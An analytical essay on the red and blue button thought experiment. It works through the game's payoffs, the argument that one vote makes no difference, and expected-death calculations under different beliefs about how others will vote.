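# Whether a duty to prevent deaths gives reason to cooperate when one choice barely affects the outcome

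## The choice and its rules

The red and blue button question is a thought experiment about risking one's life for other people. Everyone in the world votes in private by pressing one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, everyone who pressed blue dies. Pressing red is safe whatever anyone else does. Only a blue majority can save the people who press blue, but with about eight billion voters, one person's vote will almost certainly not decide the result.

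The question is a threshold game, in which many people each make a choice and a good result occurs only if enough of them pick one option. Economists and political scientists have studied such games since at least the 1980s, mostly with money at stake. The version with lives at stake has divided a much larger public. In Open Forum's *Them or us?* (2026), the games scholar Steven Conway observes that most people find the answer extremely obvious but disagree about what it is.

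### Origin and wording

Know Your Meme's entry *Red Button or Blue Button Question* dates the earliest known version of the puzzle to a Reddit poll of 20 April 2023. On 13 August 2023 the Twitter user lisatomic5 posted a version with pills instead of buttons, crediting it to a twelve-year-old child. In that version, only the lives of the people answering the poll were at stake. On 24 April 2026 Tim Urban, creator of the blog Wait But Why, posted the wording that most people now know, in which "everyone in the world" votes. If more than 50 per cent choose blue, everyone survives. If less than 50 per cent do, only those who chose red survive. *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button* (Soave 2026) reports that the YouTube producer MrBeast ran a poll with nearly the same wording on 28 April, adding "BE HONEST". Blue won all of these polls.

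Urban's wording doesn't specify what happens in an exact tie. In the pill poll, a tie counted as a win for red because blue needed more than half. *Sawtooth Problems* (2026), an essay that works out the mathematics of the question, uses the same rule. With billions of voters, the choice of tie rule makes very little difference.

Who votes matters more. According to Pirate Wires' *The internet is divided* (2026), Urban clarified that toddlers vote too, each in a private room and without help. Some of them will surely press blue, so there will be blue pressers to save even if every adult chooses red. *Sawtooth Problems* instead stipulates that children take no part and that every voter is lucid. One can then at least imagine a world in which nobody presses blue and nobody needs saving. Some of the disagreement over the buttons probably comes from people picturing different groups of voters.

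### One voter against the rest

Each voter's situation depends only on how many of the others press blue. In a group of 20, the size *Sawtooth Problems* uses for many of its graphs, more than half means at least 11 blue presses, so the choices of the other 19 can put a voter in one of three situations.

| What the other 19 do | The voter presses blue | The voter presses red |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer press blue (they fall short) | The voter dies, and so do the other blue pressers | The voter lives; the other blue pressers die |
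| Exactly 10 press blue (one short) | Everyone lives | The voter lives; the other 10 die |
| 11 or more press blue (already enough) | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |

With eight billion voters, the middle row is the case in which exactly four billion of the others press blue. A press that decides the result like this is called pivotal. *Reciprocity and Participation Problem*, a paper on voluntary contributions, opens with an example that has the same three cases. A boss needs two members of staff to act as union representatives. Volunteering is pointless if nobody else does, because one is not enough, or if two others already have. It matters only if exactly one colleague has volunteered.

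The table shows that a voter who presses red survives in every row, while one who presses blue dies in the top row. For someone who cares only about their own survival, red is therefore never worse than blue and sometimes better, which game theorists call weak dominance. The dominance is only weak because the two buttons give the same result in the middle and bottom rows, but it still lets a selfish voter choose red without predicting what eight billion other people will do.

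If the voter cares even slightly about other people, the top row still favours red, because pressing blue adds one death, the voter's own, and the bottom row is still a tie. But in the middle row ten other people live if the voter presses blue and die if the voter presses red, and the voter survives either way. Blue is strictly better there, so red no longer dominates. Pirate Wires calls red the dominant strategy but makes an exception for a voter who has the deciding vote and whose beloved mother chose blue. A strategy with such an exception is not dominant, and the exception applies in the middle row to any voter who cares about strangers, whether or not their mother chose blue.

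In *Pressing the Button*, the philosopher Kreuder (2026) draws the table with two columns, one for a blue vote below half and one for a blue vote above it. Red does at least as well as blue in both columns, even for a voter who cares about everybody. Kreuder knowingly omits the pivotal case, in which a single vote decides the outcome, on the ground that with billions of voters a decisive press is close to a statistical impossibility. That may well be right, but it is a claim about probability, and someone who relies on it still has to say how much a very small chance of saving billions should count. The rules alone therefore do not settle the choice for a voter who cares about others, since red saves one more life if blue would fall short either way, and blue saves half of humanity if the vote is decisive.

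### How deaths vary with the blue vote

Let *b* be the share of people who press blue and *N* the number of people. Then:

- deaths = *b* × *N*, if *b* is one half or less
- deaths = 0, if *b* is more than one half

If nobody presses blue, nobody dies. With eight billion voters, 800 million die if 10 per cent press blue, and 2.4 billion die if 30 per cent do. Deaths peak at four billion when exactly half press blue, and one more blue press reduces them to zero. On a graph of survivors, the line slopes down to the halfway mark and then jumps back to the top. *Sawtooth Problems* takes its title from that shape.

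Below the threshold, each additional blue press adds a death, but the press that crosses the threshold prevents them all. A campaign meant to save lives would therefore add 2.8 billion deaths if it raised the blue vote from 10 to 45 per cent and got no further. The number of deaths from a near miss depends on the threshold. If blue needed 80 per cent, just missing it would kill about four-fifths of humanity, whereas with a threshold of 1 per cent, at most about one person in a hundred would die.

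Everyone survives if everyone presses red or if a majority presses blue. Soave favors red largely because if each person does what is safest for themselves, nobody dies, so private incentives and the common good coincide. But if even one person presses blue while the rest press red, that person dies. A blue majority saves everyone even if almost four billion people press red, but if blue falls just short of a majority, billions die. When toddlers also vote, unanimous red is impossible, and even if every adult presses red, the toddlers who press blue will die.

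Soave also restates the rules so that red-pressers live regardless, and blue-pressers die unless 51 per cent of people join them. *Sawtooth Problems* has a harsher restatement, in which each person decides whether to step into a human-sized blender that is harmless if more than half of humanity steps in. Its author, a confident blue-presser, admits to staying out of the blender. The payoff table is the same in these versions, so a change of wording can reasonably alter only a voter's estimate of how many others will take the risk.

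### Comparison with other standard games

Commentators often mention the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to confess. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both confess than if they both keep silent. In the button game, everybody pressing red has no such bad result, because everybody lives. *The Egregore's Button*, an essay sceptical of the case for blue, contrasts the game with a dam that takes half a town's labour to build. Everyone drowns if nobody builds the dam, whereas everyone is fine if nobody presses blue, so the essay denies that the button game is a cooperation problem.

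The essay is right about unanimous red. But once some people have pressed blue, for whatever reason, the rest can work together to save them, and only a majority can succeed. The essay accepts that some people would press blue no matter what, but holds that there are few of them. Even a few are enough to give cooperation a purpose, though perhaps not enough to justify its risks.

The stag hunt comes closer. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes it from Rousseau's story of hunters who must all keep to their posts to catch a deer, while a passing hare tempts each of them to leave. Hunting hare is safe, but hunting stag succeeds only if the others do it too. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no hunter can do better by changing only their own choice. Skyrms's book of the same name adds that what is rational for one hunter depends on what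 that hunter believes the other will choose.

The button game has equilibria of the same two kinds. If everyone presses red, a lone switch to blue is fatal. If a majority presses blue, nobody improves their own chances by switching to red. Conway's remark in Open Forum that self-interest leads to "the Nash equilibrium" at red is too narrow, because every blue majority is also an equilibrium. A post in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* (2023), a forum thread about the pill poll, accepts that unanimous blue is an equilibrium but calls only unanimous red stable. That is correct for selfish voters, who lose nothing by switching from blue to red one at a time until the majority is gone. Voters who care about each other have a reason to stop when one more switch would end the majority, if they can tell when that is.

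The stag hunt differs from this choice in its reward. A hunter who helps catch the deer eats better than one who settles for a hare, but a voter who presses blue and wins gets only survival, which red already guaranteed. Pressing blue can therefore benefit only other people, by helping to save their lives. For voters who care about those lives and expect some people to press blue regardless, the game does become a stag hunt, in which the deer corresponds to nobody dying.

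Among the games economists study, the closest to this choice is the funding of a public good that has a fixed minimum cost. In Palfrey and Rosenthal's model (1984), from *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, each person may make a fixed contribution, and the group gets the good only if enough people contribute. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) point out in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* that a selfish person has two motives for not contributing. If the effort succeeds anyway, they enjoy the result for free, and if it fails, they have not wasted a contribution.

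Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, called these motives greed and fear and ran an experiment to separate them. Twelve groups of five people played for money. Each member could contribute a fixed sum, and all five received a reward if at least three contributed. One condition contained both motives, one only greed, and one only fear. Both motives discouraged contributions, greed more than fear.

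The button game is the version with fear but no greed. When blue wins, red-pressers and blue-pressers end up in the same position, so nobody gains by leaving the risk to others. Pressing red only protects the presser if blue loses, so "free rider" is the wrong name for someone who does it. The absence of greed may not lead to much cooperation, even though greed was the stronger motive in the laboratory, because the fear there was of losing some money, and fear of death may be stronger.

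### The question at issue

The size of the electorate makes it hard to say whether a duty to prevent deaths, or the hope of preventing all of them, can justify pressing blue, because one press almost never decides the outcome. *Sawtooth Problems* also describes the game for two best friends, where blue needs both votes. If one friend presses blue, the other's choice decides whether that friend lives. If one friend presses red, the other dies by pressing blue and lives by pressing red. Every choice therefore decides whether someone lives, and the friends' only problem is to guess what the other will press. With eight billion voters, each person still has to guess what others will press, and the danger to oneself is as great, but a single blue press has almost no chance of saving anyone.

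Other choices have the same structure. Soave compares pressing a button to voting in a presidential election, where one ballot also almost never decides the winner, and mentions a colleague who does not vote for that reason. Joining a rescue can have this structure too. A commenter in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* imagines a village threatened by an army that will call off its attack if enough villagers turn out to resist, and some villagers will fight regardless. That case is as deadly as the button choice, but most are much less dangerous. A voter whose candidate loses has lost an hour, and someone who joins too small a crew to lift a fallen tree off a stranger gets a sore back. If having little effect on the outcome is enough to excuse pressing red, it seems to excuse staying home in these cases too, unless the danger of dying is what excuses pressing red.

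## The argument that one choice makes no difference

The usual case for red combines the size of the electorate with the danger of pressing blue. A voter who accepts it could reason like this:

1. My press will almost certainly not decide the result.
2. A duty to prevent deaths gives me reason to act only so far as my act prevents deaths.
3. If I press blue, there is a serious chance that I will die.
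4. So a duty to prevent deaths does not support pressing blue.

This is the no-difference argument. It can apply to voters who care a great deal about other people, and the size of the group matters to it. The separate argument that red is the dominant choice works only for selfish voters, and works just as well in a group of 20.

### Soave's version

Soave, a senior editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that with eight billion people voting, any one voter is so unlikely to decide the result that "you would actually have to be crazy to pick blue". In his view, all a voter can do is guarantee their own survival.

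The non-voting colleague Soave mentions is Katherine Mangu-Ward, the magazine's editor in chief. In *Your Vote Doesn't Count*, Mangu-Ward (2012) cites a study of about 40,000 American state legislative elections, where a single vote decided seven of them. Another study put the chance that a random voter decides a presidential election at about one in 60 million. Soave concludes that people who vote anyway do it mostly to feel good, and he thinks much the same of people who press blue.

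The comparison with voting supports step 1 but is irrelevant to step 3, because voting is safe. Someone who won't give up an hour for a one-in-60-million chance of deciding an election is unlikely to accept a serious risk of death for a chance that may be even smaller. But the stakes are also higher, since a decisive blue press saves half of humanity, while a decisive vote only determines which of two governments takes office.

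Soave also directs the charge of selfishness at blue-pressers, comparing the choice to two paths through a jungle, one safe and one with quicksand. People who take the quicksand path are counting on others to leave the safe path and rescue them, at the risk of sinking too. In Soave's view, blue-pressers impose the same kind of obligation on everyone else. *The Egregore's Button* contains a similar complaint, that enthusiasm for blue creates the danger it is supposed to remove, whereas money and rules against theft solve problems that would exist anyway.

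That is fair to someone who walks into quicksand for no reason, but many blue-pressers think they are going in after a child who has already wandered in. They didn't create the emergency, though they may have made it worse. If they are mistaken, it is because one more rescuer will almost certainly not save anybody, which is the no-difference argument again.

### Why the argument is not egoism

Open Forum presents the case for red as a matter of "basic self-interest". Many people who press red may well be thinking only of themselves, but an altruist can accept every step of the no-difference argument. If blue will fall short, one more blue press only adds the presser's own death, and someone who values their own life exactly as much as a stranger's has a reason to avoid that death.

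A commenter on *Red vs Blue: The Parable of the Feud Within a Feud*, a short story about the buttons, argues that in a world where people know that most others choose red, even altruists "are not called upon by their values to die for no gain". The commenter adds that we may not live in such a world. This matters because a voter who doesn't know how the others will choose can't be sure that pressing blue would gain nothing.

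The argument against voting can also appeal to good motives. In *It's OK Not to Vote*, Mangu-Ward (2018) addresses a reader who is probably a good person and wants to do the right thing, and suggests spending election day on something that would actually make the world better. A red-presser can similarly argue that a person who survives can go on helping others.

### What to tell friends and children

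A participant in the forum thread *Red button or blue button dilemma* asks blue-pressers what they would recommend to the people they love. The question is awkward for them because most parents would want their child to press red, and most people would want the same for a friend. A child who presses blue takes on whatever risk there is that blue falls short, and almost certainly saves nobody.

A person who thinks first of their family also has a reason to press red, apart from saving themselves. If a mother presses blue and blue loses, her children who pressed red lose their mother, and no stranger gains anything. Pirate Wires describes the red camp as people who feel a duty to live for those closest to them and hope that their loved ones will save themselves too.

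A self-described "staunch Red" commenting on *Sawtooth Problems* argues that parents would guide their children's choice, and that a parent who guides them to blue is like one who urges them to run into traffic so as to pull them back at the last moment. This is a good objection to telling one's own child to press blue for the sake of children who would otherwise all press red. It is weaker under Tim Urban's rules, in which toddlers choose alone. Some of them will press blue whatever their parents want, so their parents' advice is not what endangers them.

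The argument from loved ones adds a real reason against pressing blue, which is the grief of the survivors. Otherwise it depends on step 1. If a mother knew that her daughter's press would decide the vote, she would have every reason to want her to press blue, because everyone would then live, including her daughter. She wants her daughter to press red because that case is so unlikely. Her wish is also partial. A father can want his son to stay out of a lifeboat crew without believing that the crew should stay ashore, and what he wants for his son does not settle what his son ought to do.

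A person can also consistently press blue without urging others to. People often accept risks for themselves that they would not urge on anyone else. *Sawtooth Problems* says that its author would press blue, but it tells the staunch Red not to switch, because each convert to blue is one more death if blue loses.

### How small the chance is

Nobody seriously disputes step 1, but estimates of the chance that one vote decides a large election differ enormously. Mangu-Ward reports a calculation by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who supposes that a candidate's victory is worth 33 billion dollars to the country and that each of the other voters has a 50.5 per cent chance of supporting that candidate. With about 122 million voters, the expected value of one more vote is 4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ dollars. If the odds of deciding the button vote were similar, even eight billion lives would be too few to make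 up for them.

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, attributes this extremely small number to Brennan's model, which treats voters as separate tosses of a coin whose bias is known exactly. Over 122 million tosses, chance variation almost cancels out, so even a lead of one percentage point makes a tie practically impossible. In real elections, forecasters don't know the bias that precisely, and favourites sometimes lose.

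Barnett therefore estimates the chance differently, supposing that a million other people vote and that the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning. When favourites lose, they usually lose narrowly, so Barnett assumes that in at least half of those cases the favourite gets between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote. The favourite then has at least a 5 per cent chance of finishing in that range, which contains about 50,000 possible totals. An exact tie is the total in the range closest to the forecast, so it should be at least as likely as any other. Its probability is therefore at least 5 per cent divided by 50,000, or one in a million. In general, one vote among *N* people has at least about a 1/*N* chance of being decisive if both sides have at least a 10 per cent chance of winning.

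For the buttons, that would be about one in eight billion. The estimate could be too high, because Barnett's reasoning assumes a forecast with a single peak. A voter who thinks that people will either panic and press red or rally and press blue, with little chance of a result in between, should consider a near-tie less likely than the estimate implies.

Soave moves from very low odds to the claim that a vote "can't influence the outcome", which doesn't follow. A vote with one chance in eight billion of changing the outcome almost certainly won't change it, but it could. Metcalf (2020), in *Ethics and the Expected Consequences of Voting*, raises the possibility that citizens must vote because of what would follow if their vote did change the result, even though it almost certainly won't. Someone who believes that only effects matter can still count possible effects. Kreuder makes the same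 point about the buttons, arguing that the huge number of voters that makes one press so unlikely to matter also means that billions of lives may be at stake.

A small example by another commenter on *Sawtooth Problems* shows the gap in the argument. With 101 voters, pressing blue saves 50 people if exactly 50 of the other 100 press red, and kills the voter if 51 or more do. Suppose the voter thinks that every total of red presses from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The chance of deciding the vote is then about 1 per cent, and the chance of dying by pressing blue is about 50 per cent. Steps 1 and 3 are true, yet a voter who cares about everyone equally has no reason to prefer red, because a 1 per cent chance of saving 50 people is worth as much as a 50 per cent chance of saving one. In a bigger group the chance of being decisive shrinks, but the number of people a decisive press would save grows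 at the same rate. The argument for red therefore needs a further premise, such as that the voter may give their own life extra weight, that a near-tie is less likely than the other totals, or that people may ignore chances this small.

### Whether only effects count

Even if one press had no chance of changing the result, someone could deny step 2. Brennan himself does not believe that only effects matter. In an example that Mangu-Ward retells, a firing squad of 100 is about to kill an innocent child, nothing can stop it, and all the bullets will strike at once. A passer-by is invited to become the 101st shooter. Accepting would make no difference to the child, but most people would think it wrong. Brennan concludes that people should not take part in collectively harmful activities when refraining would burden them little.

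The last condition limits how far the example supports pressing blue, because a shooter loses nothing by declining to shoot, whereas pressing blue may be fatal. One could also dispute whether pressing red counts as taking part in a harm, since the shooters kill the child and a red-presser only withholds help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) recommends that defenders of a duty to vote accept that single votes change little and look for another kind of reason. In its example, one person walking across a newly sown lawn would do no harm, but it seems unfair for one person to have that freedom while everyone else keeps off. Some philosophers hold instead that voters can value being among the joint causes of a good result, whether or not their votes were needed.

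People who press blue to play their part in something humanity can do together reject step 2 in this way. So do people who judge an act by what would happen if everyone did it, and some of those who press blue out of hope. People who treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose object to step 1 instead. For them, if thousands of people who think alike will press the same button, the question is whether all those presses together could decide the vote.

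### How dangerous blue is

A person who presses blue dies only if blue falls short, so step 3 depends on a forecast of the vote. Someone who expects the real vote to resemble the online polls may think blue is fairly safe. Pirate Wires doubts that most of the world would choose blue under an actual threat of death, and on that view pressing blue is close to suicide.

An optimistic forecast weakens step 3, but by itself it gives little reason to press blue, because a voter who is sure of a blue landslide can expect blue to win without them. One press is most likely to matter when the vote looks close, but then blue is about as likely to lose as to win. Some people would accept even that risk as part of their duty to save lives. They can agree with the first three steps and still reject the conclusion.

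### If everyone pressed red

Soave's other main argument, that unanimous red would save everyone, does not show that any particular person should press red. Unanimous blue would save everyone too, so the same reasoning would support pressing blue. The argument favors red only with an added premise about what other people will do. Soave partly supplies this premise by writing that red-pressers are safe "at zero cost to anyone else, providing other people also made the rational choice".

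If everyone else will press red, the last voter should too. If a billion people will press blue and the rest will press red, unanimous red is no longer possible. Red is still the better choice for one more voter, but only because blue will lose anyway.

In the forum thread *How do 3.3 billion people die if no one votes BLUE?*, one side insists that nobody needs help because all are able to help themselves. The other asks why anyone assumes that everyone would press red, which certainly won't happen with toddlers voting. A defender of red might reply that everyone who understands the rules *ought* to press red. That may be true, but a voter still has to consider the people who won't, just as a pedestrian with the right of way has to look out for drivers who won't stop.

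The no-difference argument makes it hard to rely on everyone pressing red. When people ask Mangu-Ward what would happen if everybody stopped voting, she replies that one person's decision to stay home won't change what tens of millions of others do. By the same reasoning, one person's decision to press red won't make eight billion others press it.

"Everyone should choose red" makes more sense as advice to the whole world. If 1 per cent of people ignored it, 80 million would die. Far more would die if a campaign for blue just missed a majority, though a successful campaign for blue would save everyone.

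## Counting expected deaths

The chance of deciding the vote is tiny, but a decisive press would save about four billion people. Among 101 voters who think every result equally likely, the small chance and the large number of lives cancel exactly. To check whether they also cancel among eight billion, a voter can compare the expected deaths from each button by multiplying the deaths in each possible result by its probability and adding up. The comparison depends on what the voter believes others will press and on how much the voter's own life counts against a stranger's.

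### Deriving the rule

Suppose an even number *N* of other people vote. As in the group of 20, pressing blue instead of red matters in only two cases. A voter who presses blue saves *N*/2 people if exactly *N*/2 of the others press blue, and dies if fewer do.

The expected number of other people saved is *N*/2 multiplied by the chance of an exact tie among the others. The risk to the voter is the chance that red wins, which happens if fewer than half of the others press blue.

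The chance of a tie depends on what the voter believes about the share of people who will press blue. A curve over the shares from 0 to 1 can represent this belief. It is higher where the voter thinks the result more likely, and the area under it is 1. Its height at a given share is the probability density there, written *f*. If a voter thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the blue share will be between 49 and 51 per cent, the curve's average height over that range is 0.04 ÷ 0.02 = 2.

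That stretch contains about 0.02 × *N* possible totals, and an exact tie is one of them. If the totals so close together are about equally likely, each has a probability of 0.04 ÷ (0.02 × *N*), or 2/*N*. The same reasoning works for any smooth curve:

chance of a tie ≈ *f*(½) / *N*

A commenter gives this formula for elections under a post by the statistician Gelman (2024), *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. For the buttons, the next step is to multiply by the *N*/2 people whom a decisive press would save:

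expected number of others saved ≈ *N*/2 × *f*(½)/*N* = *f*(½)/2

If a voter's belief about the blue share stays the same, the number of people they can expect to save by pressing blue does not depend on the size of the group. It is the same in a town of ten thousand as in a world of eight billion.

Let *w* be the voter's self-weight, the number of strangers' lives that the voter counts as equal to their own. An impartial person has a *w* of 1. Pressing blue is better when

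*f*(½)/2 > *w* × (chance that red wins)

Dividing the left side by the chance that red wins gives a cutoff. Blue is better for voters whose self-weight is below the cutoff, and red for voters whose self-weight is above it.

The rule assumes that a chance of saving lives counts in proportion to its size, however small. It also assumes that the voter's own choice is no evidence of what others will choose. People who reason from correlated choices reject this second assumption.

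### What different beliefs imply

| Belief about the blue share | Expected others saved | Chance that red wins | Blue is better if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anything from 0.25 to 0.75, equally likely | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Anything from 0.33 to 0.83, equally likely | 1 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Anything from 0.17 to 0.67, equally likely | 1 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
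| Bell curve around 0.60, standard deviation 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.0004 | 60 |
| Bell curve around 0.40, standard deviation 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.9996 | 0.03 |
| Peaks near 0 and 1 (the Jeffreys prior) | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The first row describes someone with no idea how the vote will go. If that person is impartial, they are indifferent between the buttons, as in the group of 101.

Ruling out landslides favours voting blue. In the second row, the voter is sure that blue will get between a quarter and three quarters of the vote. The chance that red wins is still a half, but a tie is twice as likely because the probability that was spread over the extremes has moved towards the middle. Shifting the range up or down by eight points, as in the next two rows, changes the danger to the voter but leaves the expected number of people saved at one.

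The bell curves describe voters who are fairly confident of the result. A voter who expects 60 per cent blue, give or take three points, can expect to save about a fortieth of a life by choosing blue, at a risk of dying of about one in 2,300. Blue is therefore better for anyone who values their own life at less than 60 strangers' lives. A voter who is equally confident of 40 per cent blue has the same small chance of saving everyone but is nearly certain to die by choosing blue. For that voter, blue makes sense only if they value a stranger's life about forty times as much as their own.

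The Jeffreys prior is a standard starting point in statistics for someone who knows nothing about a proportion. Its curve is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle, so it suits a voter who thinks most people will go the same way but can't tell which. Ties are then less likely, and an impartial person should press red. Both this belief and the flat one in the first row can pass for complete ignorance, but they lead to different choices, and a voter can't use the calculation to decide which to start from.

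The voter's certainty matters almost as much as which side they expect to win. The next table gives the cutoff for bell-shaped beliefs with different centres and standard deviations.

| Expected blue share | Standard deviation 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 7.6 |
| 55% | 35 | 15 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 13 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 45% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
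| 35% | below 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

An impartial voter should sometimes press blue even when red is likely to win. A voter who expects 40 per cent blue, with a standard deviation of 10 points, gives red an 84 per cent chance of winning. They should still press blue, because doing so would save an expected 1.2 lives and lose an expected 0.84. If the standard deviation were 5 points, they should press red.

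The rule also applies to other thresholds. If blue needs a share *t* of the vote, a decisive press saves *t* × *N* people, and the expected number saved is *t* × *f*(*t*). A voter who expects 60 per cent blue with a standard deviation of 3 points has a cutoff of 60 when blue needs half the vote, 16 when it needs 60 per cent, and 0.04 when it needs 70 per cent. In *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026*, a forum discussion of the buttons, one blue-presser would have stayed with blue at a threshold of 60 per cent and switched to red at 70, at least before seeing any polls. Under the rule, a fairly unselfish voter with the belief above would make the same choices.

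### Known and unknown odds

Some calculations give far more extreme answers because they assume that each voter presses blue independently with a known probability *p*. Another commenter in the same thread makes this assumption and concludes that a true utilitarian should press whichever button *p* favours. If *p* is even slightly below one half, the commenter argues, one press has practically no chance of deciding the outcome, and a voter who presses blue dies without saving anyone.

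In that model the conclusion is correct. If *p* is 0.49, the chance of an exact tie is roughly 0.9998 to the power of eight billion. That is about e^(−1,600,000), or a decimal point followed by nearly 700,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Multiplying that by four billion lives still gives practically zero.

The result depends heavily on the exact value of *p*. If *p* is 0.50, the chance of a tie is about one in 112,000, and pressing blue saves about 36,000 people on average. If *p* is 0.51, a tie is as unlikely as it was at 0.49, but a red victory is now very unlikely too. Red is only about 25 times as likely to win as the others are to tie, and a tie puts four billion lives at stake. On average, pressing blue therefore saves about 160 million times as many lives as it loses, although both numbers are far too small to care about. The commenter thinks that blue is "just barely worth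 it" for unselfish people in this case, which understates the ratio.

Moving *p* by two percentage points, from 0.49 to 0.51, thus takes the cutoff from practically zero to about 160 million. Nobody knows within two points how humanity would vote, so a voter has to average over the values that *p* might have. Nearly all the chance of a tie comes from values within a window about 14 millionths wide around one half. The probability that *p* lies in that window is about 0.000014 × *f*(½), and if it does, the chance of a tie is around one in 112,000. Multiplying the two gives *f*(½) divided by eight billion, the formula derived above. A person who accepts that voters act like independent coins can therefore still reject the tiny numbers, because they don't know the coins' bias.

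The commenter in *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026* does this too. For a voter with no idea what *p* is, the commenter calculates that pressing blue saves half a life in expectation and carries a 50% chance of dying, as in the first row of the table. The commenter recommends blue in that case, because losing half the world's population would also harm the survivors, but ends up favouring red because they expect most of the world to press red.

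We can check the model against elections, where the odds are known. In Jason Brennan's example, each of 122 million people has a 50.5 per cent chance of voting for the favourite. Barnett calculates that, under the model, the underdog would win or tie with a probability below 8.84 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, roughly the chance of winning 442 lotteries in succession when each has odds of one in a million. But real candidates who trail by one point in the polls win fairly often. Changing the 50.5 per cent to exactly 50 raises the expected value of a vote from practically nothing to more than a million dollars. If the chance of being decisive is one in *N*, which Barnett thinks is a cautious figure, the expected value is about 135 dollars.

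Barnett lists alternatives to the coin model from political science and statistics, including work by Good and Mayer from 1975 and by Chamberlain and Rothschild from 1981. Barnett reports that they all give a much higher chance of a decisive vote, often around one in *N*. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state-by-state forecasts made a week before the 2008 presidential election. They estimated that the average American voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election, the same figure that Mangu-Ward quotes against voting. The chance was about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

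One in 60 million is about twice 1/*N* for an electorate the size of the one in Brennan's example. For the buttons, a chance of twice 1/*N* would mean a density of 2 at the halfway mark and one expected life saved. The comparison is loose, because Americans choose their president state by state and the forecasters had polls and past elections to work from. Nobody has ever held a vote like the one on the buttons, which is a reason to spread one's belief over a wide range of results. Doing so keeps the chance of a tie well away from the extremes that the coin model produces.

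### Whether most beliefs favour red

In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for the AI company Softmax, Agarwal (2026) presents red as the dominant choice and discusses a possible tie in a footnote. Agarwal concedes there that blue would save other people in a tie, but argues that red is still better in expectation "under most priors", meaning beliefs like those in the tables, held before any votes come in. The claim also covers what the essay calls the most obvious utility functions, which presumably include selfish ones. It is mostly wrong for impartial voters but plainly right for selfish ones, since a large enough *w* favours red under any belief that gives red a real chance of winning.

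The reason is a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Gelman presents and discusses. Ord assumes only that the curve has a single peak. The peak then lies on one side of the halfway mark or exactly on it, and there must be a side on which the curve does nothing but rise (or stay level) towards the middle. Its height at the middle is at least its average height on that side. Since the side is half a unit wide, the average height there is twice the probability that the result falls on it. If *u* is the underdog's chance of winning, that probability is at least *u*, and so

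chance of a tie ≥ 2*u* / *N*

In an even contest, one vote therefore has at least one chance in *N* of being decisive. If the underdog has a 10 per cent chance of winning, the minimum is one in 5*N*. Gelman warns that the chance can be lower than 1/*N*, since the chance of a tie in California at a presidential election is far below one in 20 million. Another commenter points out that this is consistent with Ord's formula, which multiplies 1/*N* by twice the underdog's chance of winning, because the underdog in California has almost no chance.

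Multiplying the proof's minimum chance of a tie by *N*/2 people shows that pressing blue saves at least *u* lives on average. If the voter thinks red is no more likely to win than blue, red is the underdog and *u* is the chance that red wins, which is also the chance that a blue-presser dies. So for an impartial person with a single-peaked belief, blue is at least as good as red unless red is the favourite. In the borderline case of a flat belief, the two are equal.

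If red is the favourite, whether to press blue depends on how close blue is likely to come to winning. Barnett also assumes that favourites who lose usually lose narrowly, which raises the minimum chance of a decisive vote above Ord's, to 10*u*/*N*. Pressing blue then saves at least 5*u* lives in expectation. An impartial voter should prefer blue whenever 5*u* is greater than 1 − *u*, that is, when blue has more than a one-in-six chance of winning.

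To support the added assumption, Barnett looked at American Senate races from 2010 to 2018. The favourite in the polls lost 12 of them, only one by more than ten points. But Senate polls are much more reliable than anyone's guess about the buttons, and someone who wrongly expects red to win could easily be off by 20 points. With errors that large, one chance in six may not be enough.

Beliefs with two peaks best support Agarwal's claim, because they can make a near-tie arbitrarily unlikely. Agarwal gives some reason to hold such a belief. People who repeated the vote many times and knew the earlier results would learn to follow the usual winner, and the population would settle on one colour. Agarwal adds that the split is most likely to be even, and most deadly, in a population that can't predict itself. But humanity voting once, in private, with no earlier rounds to go by, sounds very much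 like such a population, so the argument for two peaks is stronger for a vote that people have held before.

For someone who values other people's lives above their own (*w* below 1), even the flat belief favours blue. The essay also says that the reasoning for red holds for such a person. The dominance argument favours red only because it leaves out the tie.

### One life against half a life

The voter in the earlier example thinks that any blue share from 25 to 75 per cent is equally likely. If red wins, the blue share averages 37.5 per cent, so an average of three billion people die. Red wins half the time, so the expected number of deaths among the others is 1.5 billion. By pressing blue, the voter accepts a 50 per cent chance of dying to reduce expected deaths among the others from 1,500,000,000 to 1,499,999,999.

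Pressing blue prevents one expected death among the other voters and adds half an expected death, the voter's own. Expected deaths come to 1,500,000,000 if the voter presses red and 1,499,999,999.5 if the voter presses blue. Anyone who dismisses one expected death as negligible next to 1.5 billion has to dismiss half a death as well, so the small size of the improvement doesn't justify pressing red, even though it makes red look obviously right. The half seems larger because it falls on a particular person, the voter, while the one death is spread over billions of strangers.

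A voter with this belief can still consistently choose red. They may value their own life more than two strangers' lives, as many people probably do, and whether morality allows this depends on how much risk a duty can demand. They may also refuse on principle to act on a chance as small as one in four billion. But by this calculation, choosing blue prevents twice as many expected deaths as it adds. That gives an impartial person reason to choose blue, and it does not show that one press has too little effect to matter.

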